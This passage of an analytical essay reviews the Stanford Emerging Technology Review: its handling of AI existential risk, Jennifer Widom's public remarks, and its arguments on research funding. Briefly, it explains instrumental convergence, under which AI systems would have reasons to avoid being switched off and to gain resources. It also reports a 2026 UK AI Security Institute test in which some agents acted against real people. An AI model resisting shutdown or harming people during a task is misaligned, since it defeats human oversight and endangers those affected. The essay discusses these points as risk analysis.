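But much of this case depends on the term "low-probability", which experts dispute. In the transcript published by Pekingnology, a questioner attributes to Hinton a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. This is one person's estimate and no experiment supports it, but few governments would ignore a danger of that size. In *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues (October 2025) answered the title question as a panel of five. Shafiabady, a specialist in computational intelligence, answered yes, arguing that general-purpose capabilities make misuse at scale more likely and that more capable AI can erode human control.

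Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reasons to avoid being switched off and to gain resources. The least concerned experts tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. This suggests that some of the disagreement comes from not knowing the argument, which a primer can help with. It doesn't prove the worried experts right, since people who already fear AI are more likely to read about its dangers. Even the 2023 chapter omitted instrumental convergence, and went straight from AI that learns faster than people to AI that endangers them.

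The word "distracts" is also disputed. Testing a model before release and reporting its failures can reveal both ordinary faults and early signs of more serious dangers. Attention to one need not reduce attention to the other, and the Review offers no evidence that it has.

During 2026, the 2023 chapter's distinction between doomsday and "real and immediate" risks stopped being a clear one. In the UK AI Security Institute's test of hacking skills that year, a few runs ended with agents acting against real people, and the institute paused its riskiest tests. This does not show that extinction is likely, but keeping advanced systems under control had become a practical problem for the people who test them.

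The 2026 contributors finished too early to report that test, but they could have given readers the background to understand it. A congressional aide who learned about AI from that year's chapter would know that agents sometimes drift from their goals, but not why some people who build AI think this could lead to catastrophe.

The Review's advice supports including the argument. All the professors interviewed for the 2025 edition were broadly optimistic about their fields, and the crosscutting chapter warned that a group whose members share an outlook can underestimate risks. It recommended listening to people who look for a technology's dangers before it becomes too entrenched to change. An AI chapter can follow that advice without endorsing the critics, as the 2023 chapter did in three paragraphs.

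## What Widom has said and signed about AI, and how the Review was received

Widom's published remarks on AI are short. Most come from three launch events for editions of the Review, held at Stanford in November 2023 and in Washington in January 2024 and January 2026. She was there to promote the project and spoke as its co-chair as much as she did as a computer scientist. Her longest statements on AI policy are in texts she signed with others.

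### Education, biotechnology and misuse

Widom, who has taught for three decades, makes her firmest prediction about education. According to the Hoover Institution (2026), she said at the January 2026 launch that "AI is absolutely going to change education", from primary school to university, and that teachers will have to rethink their courses from the ground up. She called this "super exciting" but acknowledged that it would take educators a lot of work. Stanford Report's *Stanford invests $10 million to rethink majors for the AI age* (2026) describes a project that Stanford's provost funded ten months later to build AI into undergraduate teaching and assessment. The project covers the whole university, so it isn't evidence of Widom's own influence.

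She also told the audience that when she first discussed the Review with officials in Washington, two years earlier, about a third of their questions were about AI. "Now it seems to be 95% AI," she said. That figure was an impression, but Widom clearly thought the focus on AI had gone too far. She urged people to read the Review on biotechnology, because she thinks the field now raises questions about what scientists should and should not research.

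The advice fit her earlier remarks. In the transcript of the first launch, the Hoover Institution's *The Stanford Emerging Tech Review* (2023), Zegart asks Widom what she finds most exhilarating in emerging technology. Widom replies that everyone would expect her to say AI. She says she is excited about AI, but perhaps more about the breadth of engineering, and names synthetic biology and new materials for energy, two fields she knew little about before she became dean.

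Zegart also asked Widom what worried her most. She answered "misuse of the technology", by people with purposes that everyone in the room would reject. The question was about emerging technology in general, and she gave no example, so she may not have been talking about AI specifically. Many people who fear extinction worry about a different danger, that an AI system will escape control and do something nobody wanted. Widom didn't mention that danger in her brief reply on stage, but this doesn't mean that she dismisses it.

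At the January 2024 launch, Widom described "a veil of mystery and even fear" around some new technologies and presented the Review as a way to help people understand them. She then asked how many people in the room fully understood what a large language model is based on. She counted one, Fei-Fei Li, and joked that she herself, a database researcher, "kind of" understood it too.

Widom describes AI as a tool for other fields. In an earlier podcast interview, which Stanford Engineering's *Jennifer Widom* summarises, she said computer science had become a way to solve problems in other disciplines. In 2023 she said professors at Stanford wanted to use AI to improve sustainability and cure disease.

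### Extinction and regulation

In these remarks and in her written statements for the launches, Widom does not discuss extinction risk or say whether governments should regulate AI. In the first statement, which appears in Stanford Engineering's *Stanford School of Engineering and the Hoover Institution unveil Stanford Emerging Technology*, she explains why Stanford is well placed to run the project. In the 2026 statement, published by the Hoover Institution, she says that technology is advancing faster than ever and that leaders need to stay informed.

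Widom's view on AI catastrophe can't be inferred from her January 2024 talk. The talk followed a framework she teaches for presenting any project: what the problem is, why it matters, why it is hard, why nobody has solved it, and what the project contributes. The problem was how to explain technology to officials, which left little room to discuss AI catastrophe. She may have addressed the subject elsewhere.

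Others discussed existential risk from AI at the same event, according to the Hoover Institution transcript. Zegart asked Senator Warner to separate hype from substance in the stories of "AI doom" and "AI boom". He joked that the answer was classified, and later said the jury was still out. Li, speaking on a panel that Widom introduced but did not join, accepted existential risk as a topic for academic discussion but saw "far more tangible, urgent social risks" in disinformation, lost jobs, privacy and bias. She opposed sweeping calls to stop AI and had not signed the 2023 open letter asking for a pause. She wanted to know whether any of its signatories had paused.

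Li advises on the Review's AI chapters, and her priorities match the direction they took over the next two years. However, no published account identifies who decided to cut the section on existential risk. Li's remarks also don't show what Widom thinks, though the two work in the same department and have appeared together at launches.

In an introductory video, Rice and Widom stress responsible use of technology and the risks if autocracies and other malign actors gain an undue advantage, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review. The Review's summary doesn't attribute the points to either speaker individually.

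### The argument about universities

The co-chairs have also made their case in the forewords and in *Tech New World*, a six-page article that Rice, Taylor and colleagues (2024) published in the magazine *Hoover Digest*, with Widom as third author. The most recent and detailed version is in the 2026 foreword, published by Stanford University.

It begins with basic research, which scientists do to answer a question, without regard to profit or a foreseeable product. This research takes years and often fails, but companies later build on what succeeds. Google, for example, came out of a National Science Foundation grant that Stanford professors used to study digital libraries in 1993, when the web had about a hundred sites. The co-chairs trace today's AI to university research on neural networks that began fifty years ago.

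The co-chairs argue that only the federal government can pay for this work on a large scale, because private investors want a return within a reasonable time. But federal spending on research and development fell from 1.86 percent of GDP in 1964 to 0.66 percent in 2016. In AI, the co-chairs expect that as researchers and compute move to companies, research will tilt towards commercial uses and the risks will become harder to study independently.

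The history is persuasive, although the examples are all successes. They show that basic research can produce enormous benefits, but not how often it does or what spending another billion dollars on it would achieve.

The spending figures are weaker. They end a decade before the edition appeared, and the co-chairs had already used them in a 2023 essay published by the Hoover Institution. They include development as well as basic research, and 1964 was in the middle of the race to the moon. The American economy was also more than four times as large in 2016 as in 1964, after inflation, so the smaller share was still more money. The co-chairs seem to have noticed this problem, since they wrote in 2023 that federal funding had "plummeted" and in 2026 that it had "plummeted in percentage terms".

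Their comparison with China is more relevant because it covers only basic research. China still spends less than the United States, but its spending is growing six times as fast and would overtake American spending by the end of the decade if the trend from 2012 to 2024 continued. China may not keep up that pace, but the projection also leaves out the cuts that the Trump administration proposed for 2026, which would make China overtake the United States sooner.

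Two other pieces of evidence about China need care. The foreword dates China's first lead in the Nature Index, a count of contributions to leading science journals, to 2024, but the article it cites is from May 2023. It also reports that more than half of the leading researchers behind DeepSeek's language model were educated and trained entirely in China. This would surprise anyone who assumes the best Chinese scientists need American universities, but Zegart co-wrote the study, so the co-chairs are partly citing their own work.

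Widom has certainly made part of this argument herself. At the 2023 launch she said that curiosity drives academic research, while companies need to make a profit, and that AI takes "massive amounts of computation that companies have that we don't have". But she drew a different conclusion, saying that Stanford was discussing how to innovate, "maybe differently from where the companies are going", on problems such as disease that companies might neglect. She has signed the warning that independent study of AI's risks will become harder, but she did not give it in her remarks at the launches.

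### Chips, people and a public computer

The foreword compares Princeton's 300 chips with Meta's 350,000. The prices per chip are similar, at $30,000 for Princeton and a little under $29,000 for Meta. But Meta also runs social networks for billions of people and needs many of its chips for that, so the gap in computing for research is smaller than the gap in purchases.

Stanford has a $30 million supercomputer called Marlowe, according to the university's *Human-Centered AI at Stanford*. That is more than three times what Princeton planned to spend, but only 0.3 percent of the estimated cost of Meta's chips.

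The evidence that universities are losing AI researchers to industry is more mixed. The co-chairs write that more than 70 percent of new AI PhDs go into industry, which leaves fewer faculty to teach the next generation. That figure alone is not enough to show this, because if universities are training many more AI researchers than they used to, a smaller share could still fill as many academic posts. Li has also moved in the other direction. At the January 2024 launch, she said that she had been chief scientist of AI at Google Cloud around 2018 and had to return to Stanford for her health care research because the data were there.

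John Taylor, then a co-chair, sounded less worried than the text. He told The Stanford Daily (*Hoover Institution and School of Engineering launch emerging technology review*, 2023) that he did not immediately see a growing disconnect between universities and government or industry, and that there is "more connectivity than people realize". Taylor was drawing on four periods of work in public policy, which are relevant to how well professors and officials know each other, but much less to whether a university can afford to study a large model.

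One proposed remedy is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a federal programme to give university and civil-society researchers shared compute, data and tools. The National Science Foundation opened a pilot in the same week as the January 2024 launch. Senator Todd Young of Indiana, who spoke at the launch, co-sponsored the CREATE AI Act, a bill meant to establish the full programme. The federal task force that designed NAIRR had estimated its cost at $2.6 billion over six years. This is about a quarter of the estimated price of Meta's chips, so even the full programme would not let universities match a leading company.

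Universities may not need to match a company's computing power to study AI risks. Testing a finished model takes much less computing than training it, and a tester's main difficulty may be getting the company's permission to examine the model's inner workings. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute can also do this testing. The foreword treats research universities and companies as the main alternatives and says little about such public institutes.

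At the launch, Li said that companies cannot "grade their own homework", which is a good reason to have an independent body do the work. She also said that Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence was the only academic institute running public tests of language models. The argument for independence would hold even if federal research spending had never fallen.

### Informing and advocating

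The co-chairs' phrase "informing, not advocating" broadly fits the ten technology chapters, which set out policy questions without recommending how Congress should vote. It fits the foreword much less well, because the signatories make clear there that they want more federal money for basic research and want the United States to lead in technology.

The Review is open about both aims. The 2026 foreword calls continued American leadership "essential". Axios observed in 2023 that Hoover clearly believes the United States and its allies should lead. Rice asked the reporters what kind of world people would live in if an authoritarian country like China won the race.

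In the foreword, the co-chairs offer a reply of sorts. They argue that research depends on the freedom to criticise a government, admit failure and share findings, and that authoritarian countries restrict these freedoms. They add that the United States cannot succeed alone and should cooperate with China on shared dangers. These arguments defend the goal of American leadership, but they don't show that the Review is neutral about it, and the co-chairs don't claim that it is.

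Widom ended her January 2024 talk by saying that better understanding between researchers and officials would "help secure our country's leadership in innovation".

This matters for AI because a reader who starts from the need to lead will count any rule that slows American companies as a loss. Rice made that connection in the Axios report, where she cautioned against regulating too soon and accepting limits that adversaries won't. But at the January 2024 launch, Warner said it would be "crazy" to assume that every guardrail slows innovation and lets China win. He pointed out that governments put safety rules on cars long after cars were on the road, but that Congress waited to fix social media and then did nothing. Both positions are compatible with wanting America to lead, so people who share that goal can still disagree about how strictly to regulate AI.

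The line between informing and advocating is even less clear on research funding. At the January 2024 launch, Li told the audience that Congress needed to pass the CREATE AI Act, and Zegart, introducing Young, called the bill very important and noted that the Review discusses it. Li was speaking for herself, as the co-chairs' rule allows. But Herbert Lin, who directs the project, said of the need to keep university research going that "we're trying to advance that point of view here". A year later, speaking in a Senate office building with two senators beside her, Rice credited universities with much of America's technological success and asked the audience to remember this when thinking about federal funding (Hoover Institution, 2025).

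Stanford receives federal research money and Widom runs one of its schools, so the co-chairs have an interest in the conclusion, though that doesn't make them wrong. Widom said in 2023 that her faculty are "generally impartial" because they don't need to make a profit. The 2026 foreword complicates this claim by listing companies that Stanford faculty, researchers and former students have founded, including Alphabet and Nvidia. Rice's undated biography on the Review's website lists a seat on the board of C3.ai, an AI software company. A professor with no shares in a company is a better judge of its products than its own staff, but academics in Silicon Valley aren't always disinterested.

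Hoover's promotion of the Review has been less careful than the text. The only speaker from outside Stanford at the first launch was Marc Andreessen, a technology investor and Meta board member who had just published a manifesto defending technological progress. He attacked the precautionary principle, the idea that developers should prove a technology harmless before they release it. Rice pressed him on whether technologists have a duty to consider consequences, but the programme included no critic of the industry. Hoover also sends people who request the 2025 edition a page in which it asks for a donation and presents the report as part of its commitment to keeping America's "edge in innovation".

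### Praise, press and influence

Senators from both parties have helped launch the Review, and Young has been its warmest supporter. In January 2024 he called it an "invaluable resource", and in February 2025 he said he had read it consistently since the first edition. In 2026 Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, and Dave McCormick, a Republican from Pennsylvania, spoke at the launch. McCormick said continued American leadership was "within our grasp" but depended on the right choices about regulation, talent, immigration and basic research.

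Guests at a launch rarely criticize the publication, so their praise is weak evidence of its influence. Young's praise is slightly stronger evidence because he says he has kept reading the Review. But he had worked on the CHIPS and Science Act, which became law in 2022, before the Review's first edition. When he told the 2025 audience that the country should not be cutting research, he was stating a position he had held for years.

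Press coverage has been modest and mostly descriptive. For *Stanford's Hoover Institution launches new effort on 'emerging technologies' and policy*, an article that preceded the first edition, The College Fix asked Hoover how it hoped to affect policy. Hoover acknowledged the question but had not answered it a month later. The blog Discoveries in Health Policy (2025) summarised the second edition for readers in health care and biotechnology and recommended several chapters.

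Independent criticism of the Review is hard to find, probably because experts have little reason to review a primer for beginners and a text without recommendations gives opponents little to dispute. It is also possible, though less likely, that specialists agree with it. The sharpest doubts have come from supporters of the project. Warner questioned whether a list of technologies was a good idea, and John Hennessy, a former Stanford president who advises the Review, warned that an annual report would not be enough for policymakers to keep up.

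The co-chairs took Hennessy's advice and added briefings, podcasts and courses. Widom said in 2023 that a call with the advisers had been "very eye opening", because she had imagined that a member of Congress might take an excellent paper home and read it in an evening. The number of briefings shows that officials were willing to listen, but not that the Review changed what they did. Showing that would require a bill, budget or hearing that came out differently because of the Review, and neither the launch speakers nor the press reports name one.

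Policy has moved against the co-chairs on research funding, the subject on which they argue hardest. In January 2024 Young told the launch audience that the CHIPS and Science Act had authorised $170 billion for research and development over five years, which allowed Congress to spend the money but did not require it to. Two years later, the co-chairs reported in their foreword that the promised increases for basic research had been scrapped.
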